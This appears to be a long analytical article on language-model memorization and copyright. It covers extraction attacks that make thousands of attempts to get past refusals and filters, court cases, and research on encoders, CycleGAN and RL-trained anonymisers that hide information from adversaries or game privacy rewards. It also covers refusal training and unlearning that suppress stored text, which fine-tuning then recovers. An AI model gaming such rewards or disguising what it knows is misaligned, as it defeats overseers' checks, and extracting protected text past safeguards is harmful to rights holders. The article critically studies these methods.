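A single count of attempts gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If each attempt on Claude had the same independent chance of success, a first success on attempt 258 would be consistent, at the 95% level, with any rate from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 10,000. For GPT-4.1's 5,179 attempts, the range is about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 200,000. These ranges overlap, and even if the two systems had identical success rates, one count would be at least twenty times the other in about one comparison out of ten.

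The other books are better evidence of a difference, because GPT-4.1 almost always needed more attempts than Claude, often between 10 and 1,000 times as many. To estimate either model's success rate for one book, researchers would have to repeat the whole search. Ten successes would give an estimate with a standard error of about a third of its value.

### How much text the prompt supplies

Extraction means little if the user has pasted the passage into the prompt and asked the model to repeat it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by comparing the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. The adversarial compression ratio is

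ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly

Schwarzschild and colleagues divide a text's length in tokens by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it, and count the text as memorized when this ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is 1 or less if the shortest prompt has to quote the whole passage. If a five-token prompt elicits a fifty-token passage, the ratio is at least 10. A prompt that short can contain little of the text, so the model must have supplied most of the information.

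An automated search looked for prompts that make a model reproduce a text but are shorter than the text itself. It found none for text the models could not have memorized, which included 100 random strings and a set of sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. For famous quotations, it found one nearly half the time on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. It also found them for some Wikipedia sentences, typically ones whose wording appears many times online.

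The ratio can reveal memorized text that a safeguard hides. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused an ordinary request for one. But the instruction had not changed the model's weights, and a search found a prompt that still produced the quotation, using nearly the same number of extra tokens as without the instruction.

The search finds a short prompt but cannot prove that no shorter one exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio, and a low value may only mean the search was weak. A high value can also mislead, because a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" produces a long output from a simple rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

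Counting tokens also treats them all as equally informative. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one freely chosen token can carry log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. Suppose a token of ordinary English carries about 4 bits for a model that has read the text before it. A new fifty-token passage then contains about 200 bits, which could in principle fit into 13 freely chosen tokens. The ratio of passage length to prompt length would be almost 4, even though the model had memorized none of the passage. The Pythia models showed no sign of decoding such prompts, since none of the news sentences could be compressed, but another model might behave differently.

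Researchers should test the threshold on unseen text for each model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that they could also require a higher ratio than an ordinary compression program achieves. The team worked mostly with small open models and did not measure how much the leading commercial systems had memorized.

### Can enough effort force any output?

A company accused of copying might argue that a determined user can make a model output anything. That argument is good when the prompt contains the text, but otherwise it gets much weaker as the extracted passage gets longer.

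Making n attempts can raise the chance of a given output by at most a factor of n. If a model has never seen a fifty-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, it produces the passage with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ per attempt, and 5,179 attempts raise this to at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The longest Harry Potter passages ran to thousands of words. Thousands of prompts can reveal text that the model was already fairly likely to produce under some of them, but they cannot explain an output this improbable.

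This calculation assumes that the prompts contain no information about the passage. A search program that has the target text can put some of that information into an odd-looking prompt, so the compression ratio counts the prompt's length.

The objection is stronger for short secrets. If a user makes a model guess 5,179 random four-digit PINs, any particular PIN has about a 40% chance of coming up, even if the model has never seen it. Formulaic text has the same problem. If each token in a fifty-token notice has a probability of 0.8, the model will produce the notice word for word about once in 70,000 tries, so 5,179 tries have about a 7% chance of producing it. An investigator should therefore check whether the real PIN comes up more often than other PINs, or whether a notice from the training data comes up more often than similar ones from outside it.

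Experiments with unseen text support this answer. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails that Pythia had not trained on. With 500,000 tries, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The unseen emails came from a spam dataset, so formulaic wording may explain some of those matches. Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, and could not get any of them to continue it correctly. ANI asked ChatGPT to reproduce its articles exactly but could not show the Delhi court a verbatim copy.

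A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about what a model has memorized. Ahmed and colleagues also tried and failed to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a well-known collection of training texts, but the systems may still have memorized it. Someone with access to the weights might recover suppressed text by training the model further.

A successful bypass shows that the safeguard failed for at least one prompt, but not that the model learned to get around it, because the user's search for a prompt that works is enough to explain the success. The same is true of the altered prompts that got past Copilot's filter.

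Thousands of attempts to bypass a filter show that a user is persistent but not why, because researchers testing a safeguard can be as persistent as someone trying to obtain a free book. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, notified the four companies and waited 90 days before publishing. Conversely, someone who obtains a chapter with one ordinary request has not searched for a bypass, whatever they plan to do with the text.

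### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles. OpenAI replied the next month that the newspaper had "intentionally manipulated prompts, often including lengthy excerpts of articles", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *OpenAI challenges New York Times lawsuit on fair use and copyright*. It also suggested that the Times had picked its examples from many attempts. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) reports that OpenAI also admitted that a "rare bug" could produce exact quotes. The newspaper's lawyers answered in 2024 that they had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

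Both sides could be right about what happened. A long excerpt in the prompt makes the right continuation more likely, and choosing the best of many attempts exaggerates how often it appears. But if ChatGPT produced several of the paragraphs that follow the excerpt, word for word and without fetching them from the web, the model had almost certainly memorized them. A measure of the model's contribution should count only the text that the Times did not supply.

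OpenAI also said the examples seemed to come from old articles that had spread across many other websites. This may explain why the model memorized them, since Hayes and colleagues found that text repeated more often in the training data was easier to extract. It does not suggest that the Times put the articles into the output.

The argument has since moved to ordinary users' conversations. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI said in a brief filed on 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. These are OpenAI's claims, and the court has not ruled on them.

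Taken at face value, 24 in 20 million is 1.2 per million conversations. This rate combines how often users ask for an article with how often ChatGPT then supplies it. It would be 1.2 per million whether users asked for an article's text in one conversation in 100,000 and ChatGPT reproduced it 12% of the time, or they asked in one in 1,000 and ChatGPT reproduced it 0.12% of the time. The experts could distinguish these cases by also counting the requests in the logs. The overall rate is useful for estimating how much copying ordinary use produces, but it is a poor measure of how much the model has memorized. A count of verbatim copies also leaves out near-copies.

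The news organisations asked for sanctions that could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. On 14 August 2026 OpenAI urged the judge to refuse, as Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The company denied that it had violated an order to preserve evidence or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material. Preservation matters because deleted conversations could bias the sample if they differed from those that remained.

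Who counts as the copier also affects which legal claims are available. A company can be held responsible for contributory infringement if it helps someone else infringe, and for OpenAI that person could be a ChatGPT user. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, bars the contributory claim four news companies brought against it, according to Clough (2026), in *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*.

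OpenAI asked the court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use, and the request was still pending on 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The publishers have also asked for a partial ruling, but only on training, so a decision on their motion need not settle whether the newspaper or the model was responsible for a particular output.

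### When the user only asks for the lyrics

A Munich court has considered whether the user or the operator controls what a chatbot produces. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that simple requests for a named song's lyrics could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost exactly. OpenAI argued that users' prompts caused the outputs and that it did not control them.

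Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that on 11 November 2025 the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the infringing outputs because the company designs and trains the models that generate them.

The source of the words was easier to identify here than in the New York Times case. Both parties agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. A request that names a song specifies which text to produce but supplies almost none of it, and the court found the results too long and complex to be a coincidence. Some answers contained invented lines, but the songs were still recognisable.

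According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI also pointed out that the model's parameters stay fixed after training, while its outputs depend on prompts and random sampling. This is a fair description, but if many differently worded requests produce the same verse, neither the wording nor the sampling explains well where the verse came from. GEMA argued that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the training process and set up the decoding, and the court agreed that the operator had enough control to be liable.

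The requests were so simple that the court did not have to decide who would be responsible if a user had needed thousands of attempts to get past a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues note that the difference between simple and adversarial prompts may matter in copyright cases. A court could accept that a model has memorized a book and still hold a user partly responsible for an output they worked hard to extract.

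The same Munich court later ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model copies the songs because users can get the originals out of it, and compared this to the way an MP3 file stores music imperfectly.

OpenAI is appealing the GEMA judgment, Deutschlandfunk reported in *Rechtsstreit* (2026) on 28 April. The company says the court misunderstood how the models work, and that they learn statistical relationships from large datasets and do not store copies that someone can simply retrieve.

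## Does a model trained against a privacy or copyright test learn to hide what it knows?

Training against a privacy or copyright test changes the model's weights, whereas a user's search for a bypass does not. Gradient descent can improve the test score either by removing the protected information or by leaving it in a form the test misses.

Researchers have found information surviving in this way in a small text classifier and an image translator. The evidence for language models is much weaker. One team reports that a model learned to disguise private details because a flawed reward favoured doing so, but its figures barely support this.

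### Training an encoder against an adversary

A bank that uses applicants' writing to decide on loans may not want race to affect the result. Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because people's wording can reveal it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a popular remedy on tweets. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is positive or negative. Meanwhile a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the author's race from the same numbers. (The race labels were estimates based largely on dialect.) All three networks train together on one objective:

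min over h and c, max over a: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ × L(a(h(x)), z)

Here x is a tweet, y its sentiment and z its author's race, while h is the encoder, c the classifier and a the adversary. L is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and λ sets the weight of the race term. The first term trains the encoder and the classifier to predict sentiment. The second trains the adversary to predict race, and its minus sign means that the encoder is trained to make the adversary fail.

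The encoder can make the adversary fail without removing any information. With two equally common groups, an adversary that has no information about group membership does best by giving each group a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the encoder causes it to give the right group a probability of only 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. At any given moment, the encoder therefore gains more by causing wrong predictions than by removing the information the adversary uses.

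Suppose the encoder stores race as +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Once the adversary has learned this code, the encoder can swap the signs, and the adversary will be wrong every time until it relearns. If the swaps continue, the adversary's average accuracy may stay near 50%, even though anyone who stopped training and studied the stored values could read race perfectly. Fully retraining the adversary after every change to the encoder would prevent this, but in practice the two networks take small training steps at the same time.

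### What a new classifier recovered

Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from each group, so guessing would be right half the time. When they trained an encoder without an adversary, a classifier could identify race from the encoder's output 64.5% of the time. When they added an adversary, its accuracy soon fell to about chance and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

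They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, yet it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The standard error on 10,000 tweets is half a percentage point, so sampling noise cannot explain the result.

Adversarial training removed some of the information, cutting the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6. But anyone who looked only at the adversary's score would have thought it had fallen to zero. The same gap appeared for gender and age, and when the main task was predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg point out that an earlier paper on private text representations had reported only the adversary's accuracy.

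### Evasion or a weak adversary?

The encoder may have learned to store race in a form this adversary could not detect, or the adversary may have been too weak to find information that was never well hidden.

The attacker had the same design as the adversary, so a network of that size could read the information. However, the attacker learned from a frozen encoder, while the adversary had to follow one that kept changing, so the adversary may have fallen behind. One could check this by freezing the encoder and continuing to train the original adversary. If it soon matched the attacker, it had only fallen behind.

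Larger adversaries gave mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which helped with gender and age but never brought the attacker's accuracy below 56.0% in the main race experiment. Training against two adversaries at once gave an attacker accuracy of 57.4%, slightly higher than with one, while five lowered it to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder failed to learn the main task at all. Restarting the adversary from time to time brought no improvement over the other methods, which suggests that the encoder had not specialised against one adversary's current weights.

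Even on the tweets that the encoder and adversary trained on, an attacker could still predict the attribute better than by guessing. The attacker saw only those tweets and was right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time, depending on the task and attribute. If training had cleaned those tweets, the attacker would have had to guess.

Part of the leakage may come from rare words. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training did not update these words often enough to remove their association with one group.

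Incomplete removal therefore seems enough to explain Elazar and Goldberg's results, though a specially adapted encoding remains possible. To tell these apart, researchers could train one encoder against one classifier design and a second against a very different one, then attack both encoders with new classifiers of each design. If each encoder leaked mostly to the design it wasn't trained against, training had adapted it to its adversary. If both designs did equally well on both encoders, removal was probably just incomplete. A much stronger attacker would also show how much information was left in total. Elazar and Goldberg kept the attacker's design fixed, so their experiments don't allow this comparison.

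### An image translator that hid its source

Training plainly did find a hidden encoding in an experiment on images, although the objective had nothing to do with privacy. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system that converts pictures of one kind into another. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two more networks checked that the results looked real, and a further term in the loss rewarded accurate reconstruction:

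‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This term is small when a photograph x survives conversion to a map and back, and when a map y survives the opposite trip.

An ordinary map leaves out details such as the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so the original image cannot be accurately reconstructed from it. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots reappeared on a white roof that the map had shown as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that had looked empty.

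Disturbing the signal confirmed its role. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, which showed that the two translators had adapted to each other.

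Training hid the detail in the maps because the reconstruction term rewarded keeping it. The networks that checked for realism could not detect the signal, but that alone would not have produced it, since maps without it would have passed just as well. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps an extra channel in which the system could store the detail openly. Other researchers later used the effect on purpose. The survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that uses CycleGAN to conceal information in images.

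Race and sentiment were unrelated in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, so information about race was less useful for their encoder's main task. They also tested a version in which race was correlated with sentiment and therefore helped with that task. The attacker's accuracy after adversarial training was then 60.6%, compared with 56.0% on the balanced data. But its accuracy without adversarial training was also higher than on the balanced data, at 73.5%, so the training removed a similar share of the attacker's advantage in both versions.

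### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

In Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, the thing to suppress is memorized text. The researchers gave a model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorized original x, using the loss

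−log σ(β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β × log[π(x) / π₀(x)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model as it started, β is a scaling factor, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the original less likely.

A model could lower the loss by changing one word and reproducing the rest of the passage, because cutting a single token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 makes the whole passage 99 times less likely.

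The results suggest that the models did not mainly learn to hide what they knew. Chen and colleagues tested passages they had not trained on and counted a continuation as copied if more than half of the original tokens appeared in the right order, so a copy with one altered word would still count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copying rate fell from 33.4% to 21.6% on web text and from 15.6% to 1.6% on books. When they trained on random passages instead of memorized ones, the rate for books fell only to 12.6%.

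Chen and colleagues also measured how much the model's stories overlap with a large training collection. The share of eleven-token runs that also occur in the collection fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, while the share of five-token runs barely moved, from 99.0% to 98.4%. They speculate that the model learned to leave a memorized passage only after reproducing a long stretch of it, which would resemble the output of a verbatim filter. However, almost every five-token run in ordinary English occurs somewhere in a collection that large, so the five-token share would stay high even if the model had stopped copying altogether.

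Close paraphrase is a bigger gap, because the training favours text that keeps the original's meaning and the tests mostly count shared wording. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not target copying of events, characters or style, so the experiment cannot show whether that kind of copying fell.

The memorized text also stayed in the model. In one version, Chen and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, a model based on Llama, to obey an instruction that either allowed or discouraged copying. When the instruction allowed copying, the model recalled famous texts 27.5% of the time, close to the 28.0% before training. When the instruction discouraged it, recall fell to 10.5%. They wanted to control copying while keeping useful quotations, so the training achieved their goal. The result would be misleading only if a developer presented the lower copying rate as proof that the text was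 gone.

ParaPO trains a model on a fixed set of pairs, so the model never gets feedback on its own writing. Reinforcement learning would provide that feedback and give the model more opportunity to find a weakness in a copyright test. We searched for published cases of a language model gaming a copyright reward in this way and found none, though some may exist.

### Rewarding a model for leaving out private details

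Some privacy tests have already served as rewards. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to share only what a task requires, such as giving a clinic a patient's name without the details of her insurance. GPT-4 generated about 700 tasks, each with keywords that the answer should contain and others that it should not. The reward was

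R = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

or −1 if the answer broke the required format.

A model could game this reward by rewording the secret. If the restricted keyword is "diabetes", an answer that mentions the patient's insulin reveals the same thing without a penalty. But unlike CycleGAN's objective, this reward gives the model no incentive to convey the secret, so leaving it out scores just as well and is probably easier to learn.

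Training raised the share of answers with no restricted keyword from 46.9% to 75.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This test used the same keyword matching as the reward, so it could not detect restricted information that the model had reworded. PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations that covers the actions of AI assistants, gives better evidence. Lan and colleagues report that training reduced leakage on this benchmark by up to 40%.

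The reward also covered only the final answer, although the models first wrote out their reasoning about each personal detail. A low score therefore doesn't rule out leakage if a product shows that reasoning to other people.

### Rewarding a model for fooling an attacker

Anonymisation puts more pressure on a model to disguise information, because the rewritten text has to keep its meaning. *AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite online comments so that an attacker could not infer personal attributes such as age or income. The model itself served as the attacker, using skills it had learned in an earlier stage. Half of the reward measured how well the rewrite preserved the original, and the other half was 1 if the attacker guessed wrong and 0 if it guessed right.

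Like the minimax objective, this reward can favour misleading the attacker. Suppose the attribute is gender and both answers are equally likely. If a rewrite removes every clue, the attacker is right half the time, and the average reward is 0.5. A rewrite that reliably suggests the wrong gender earns 1. If a more capable reader can still find the real clue, the higher score gives the author no extra protection.

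The reward rose steadily during training, but the results on 200 test texts hardly changed. The share of attributes guessed wrongly rose from 62.6% before reinforcement learning to 63.7% after it, and the text-preservation score rose from 0.78 to 0.79. These results are roughly what we would expect if the model had learned to fool only its training attacker, but also if reinforcement learning had achieved little or the reward had risen because the rewrites stayed closer to the originals. To tell these explanations apart, Shao and colleagues would have to plot the two halves of the reward separately and run an outside attacker on the same rewrites.

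### The reported case of disguise

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) make the most direct claim that a language model learned to game a privacy reward. They started with a small Llama model that had learned to anonymise by imitating GPT-4o's rewrites, following *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025). They then applied reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the starting model as both attacker and judge of meaning. They measured leakage with GLM-5, a much stronger outside model, whereas the earlier paper that Elazar and Goldberg criticised had relied on its training attacker's score.

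They report that when the reward penalised only correct guesses, the model kept the revealing detail and reworded it just enough to mislead the training attacker. GLM-5 could still recover the detail. They then changed the reward to penalise any confident guess, right or wrong, which removes the advantage of misleading the attacker. They also describe another, cruder form of specification gaming, in which the model produced nearly empty rewrites that leaked nothing but were useless, until they added a limit on length.

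Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's evidence for disguise comes from 500 difficult texts, on which GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of attributes under the first reward and 37.7% under the second. But the method rewrites each text several times, and the first figure comes from round two while the second comes from round three. They had chosen the round with the best balance of privacy and meaning for each version. The table uses their full results to compare matching rounds. It gives the percentage of attributes that GLM-5 inferred correctly, which before rewriting was 62.0% for the ordinary texts and 78.1% for the difficult ones.

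| Training | Ordinary texts, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Difficult texts, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.3, 43.6, 38.8 | 64.1, 59.6, 56.4 |
| Penalty for correct guesses only | 38.3, 30.1, 25.2 | 52.1, 43.0, 39.5 |
| Penalty for any confident guess | 37.8, 28.1, 23.4 | 51.9, 43.6, 37.7 |
| Penalty for any confident guess, ignoring the degree of confidence | 63.9, 62.6, 64.3 | 78.5, 77.6, 77.3 |

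The two rewards never differ by more than 2 points at the same round, and the supposedly flawed reward does slightly better in the second round on the difficult texts. The measurements vary by more than that. The figure for the full method after one round on ordinary texts is 31.9% in the main results but 37.8% in the comparison of variants.

Leakage also fell under the flawed reward, from 56.4% to 39.5% on the difficult texts after three rounds. The model may have disguised some leaks, but most of the drop that GLM-5 measured was real protection. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh may well have seen disguised rewrites during training, but they give no example.

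For the version in the table's last row, the reward counted how many attributes the attacker guessed confidently but ignored how confident it was. After reinforcement learning, the model leaked far more than it had before, and about as much as the original texts.

The training method offers a likely explanation. For each text the model writes eight versions, and training favours those that beat the group's average:

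advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all eight versions expose the same number of attributes, they differ only in how well they preserve the meaning. Meaning has a weight of just 0.1 in the reward, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that weight. Training then pushes the model to leave the text unchanged, because that preserves the meaning best. The model scored 0.99 for preserving the text, as this explanation would predict. Such a model leaves the private details visible instead of learning to hide them. If its reward rose during training, this would be a clearer failure than the reported disguise, but Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh do not publish the reward.

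Testing the claim of disguise would require reporting how often the training attacker guessed correctly on the same rewrites that GLM-5 judged. If the model had learned disguise, the training attacker's accuracy would fall much further than GLM-5's under the first reward, and the gap would shrink under the second. The training attacker already makes these guesses to compute the reward.

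## Do refusal training and unlearning remove memorized text or only stop it from appearing?

Developers can train a finished model to stop producing protected text. Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain requests, while unlearning usually penalises it for answering correctly about chosen material. Both change the weights, but developers mostly judge the result by the model's output. When researchers trained such models a little more on other material, much of what had seemed gone came back.

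### What the training rewards

In refusal training, developers collect requests that the model should decline, such as a request for a chapter of a novel, and reward the model for declining them. The reward does not depend on whether the weights still contain the chapter, so a model that had lost the chapter but tried to write it anyway would score worse than one that had kept it and refused.

Unlearning has a more ambitious name, but its objectives often have the same weakness. A common one, gradient difference, is

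loss = −L(forget set) + α × L(retain set)

where L is the model's average loss on a set of texts, the forget set is the material to remove, and the retain set is material the model should keep. Because of the minus sign, gradient descent makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The second term, with weight α, keeps it good at everything else. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods of this kind assume that a model's answers to a held-out set of questions show what knowledge remains.

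An invented example shows why gradient descent may suppress facts instead of removing them. Suppose a model stores 100 facts on the topic to forget, and the score it gives the right answer to question i is

scoreᵢ = g × mᵢ

Here mᵢ is how strongly the model stores fact i, and g is a gate that all 100 facts must pass through to reach the output, with every value starting at 1. Either erasing the 100 stored values or closing the gate would bring all the scores to zero. Facts on other topics don't use this gate, so the retain term is the same either way.

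Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the total score. The gate affects all 100 scores and each stored value affects only one, so the gate moves 100 times as far. With a step size of 0.01, one step takes g from 1 to 0 and each mᵢ from 1 to 0.99. The model now fails every question but still stores 99% of each fact.

If someone then trains the model to answer 80 of the questions again, the first training step raises the gate to about 0.79. Scores on the other 20 questions rise to 0.78, even though the model was not retrained on them. If the original training had erased the stored values and left the gate open, the same step would have begun to restore only the 80 retrained answers.

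A real network may not contain a single gate like this, but gradient descent will favour suppression wherever one change can hide many memorized texts.

The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended to suppress it, and calls suppression more pragmatic because complete removal is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, where the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting but may still contain it. The survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge.

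### Books that came back after further training

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether commercial models that refuse to recite novels still store them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall in runs of five or more words that the model also produced. They pooled 100 attempts for each excerpt and discarded overlaps with the prompt.

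Before the further training, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% and never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reached 85–90% coverage on some books, and the longest passage copied without a break was more than 460 words. For 51 of the books, the models trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51, and average coverage was still 48.5%. For the other 30, the models trained on different books by the same author, and average coverage was 35.2%. The 51 books included many bestsellers, and the models generally reproduced more of popular books.

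The long copies are strong evidence that the models already contained the text. The further training did not include these books, and the prompts only summarised them, so neither could have supplied hundreds of words in the right order. The writing task seems to have made stored text accessible again.

Liu and colleagues also varied the text used for the further training, testing each resulting model on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had about the same effect as Murakami's, so the effect does not depend on training with copyrighted books. Synthetic stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data, and training on familiar text restores access to other text learned at the same time.

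According to Cooper, who reviewed the results, the synthetic stories raised GPT-4o's coverage of the Atwood novel from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copy stayed at 18 words. Gemini and DeepSeek produced copies of 64 and 90 words after the same treatment. The comparison covered only one book, so the difference between real novels and synthetic stories may be smaller for other books.

### How much of the coverage is memorized text

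Cooper considers the coverage figures invalid as a measure of memorization. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words, and a capable model could produce many five-word runs by chance. The summaries could also supply the words. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence. Removing five-word overlaps with the prompt would not catch this. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage between 20% and 51% but no copied passage longer than 20 words.

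Cooper also objected that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper does, and its figures partly support him. In the tests on authors other than Murakami, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Coverage averaged 48.5%, so these longer runs made up about 3% of a typical book. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

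The same version estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Liu and colleagues compared each book with text that the further-trained models had written for an unrelated book, and average coverage was 11.1%. GPT-4o's original 7.36% is lower, so it is not evidence of copying. But the prompts for the unrelated text did not summarise the book being scored, so the estimate leaves out any words that a summary would have supplied.

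Liu and colleagues tested for that problem separately and found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the length of the longest copy the model produced. This helps confirm the long copies but provides little evidence about the five-word runs. As Cooper suggests, a better control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' original training.

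Cooper accepts that the long copies are genuine and that further training can reveal memorized text. He cites earlier work in which he and others recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of each book the models store. A 460-word copy shows that a model stored that passage, but 85% coverage does not show that it stored 85% of the book.

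He also doubts that these outputs could replace the books. The covered words are scattered through other text, and putting them in order requires a copy of the original. He estimates that all the experiments together cost thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Meta published two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, a base model that continues text and an instruction-tuned one that acts as an assistant. This let Liu and colleagues test the model on the same books before and after instruction tuning, and again after further training on Murakami's novels.

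| Version | Coverage of the tested books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model after further training | 49.7–80.3% |

After instruction tuning, coverage of some books was close to the chance estimate. Training on Murakami then brought their text back, which could not have happened if the tuning had erased it. The same happened with two French novels, although all the further training was in English.

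These figures use the measure that Cooper criticises, but other work supports the starting point. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much of 200 books had been memorized by models that had not been trained as chatbots. The amount varied greatly, and in extreme cases a model could generate a whole book almost word for word.

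The recovery was incomplete, and it is not clear why. Instruction tuning may have removed some of the text, or the further training may not have restored the model's ability to produce all of it. It is also unclear which part of Meta's tuning caused the original drop. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer as an assistant as well as to refuse, and a model that no longer continues documents will recite fewer of them even if nobody trained it not to copy.

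A filter outside the model's weights can keep working after further training. Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it was about to recite, which lowered some of its scores.

Suppressing memorized text may matter legally even if the text remains in the model. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of the lawsuits they discuss.) If they are right, a refusal that holds up in ordinary use could help a company. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that recent fair-use rulings assumed the safeguards worked, so weak safeguards should count against the company.

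A model's refusals cannot support claims about what it stores, such as OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

### Retraining on four-fifths of the facts

The best test of unlearning uses facts instead of passages. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had originally learned 1949. In symbols,

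I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that stores the answer and refuses to give it does not meet this definition.

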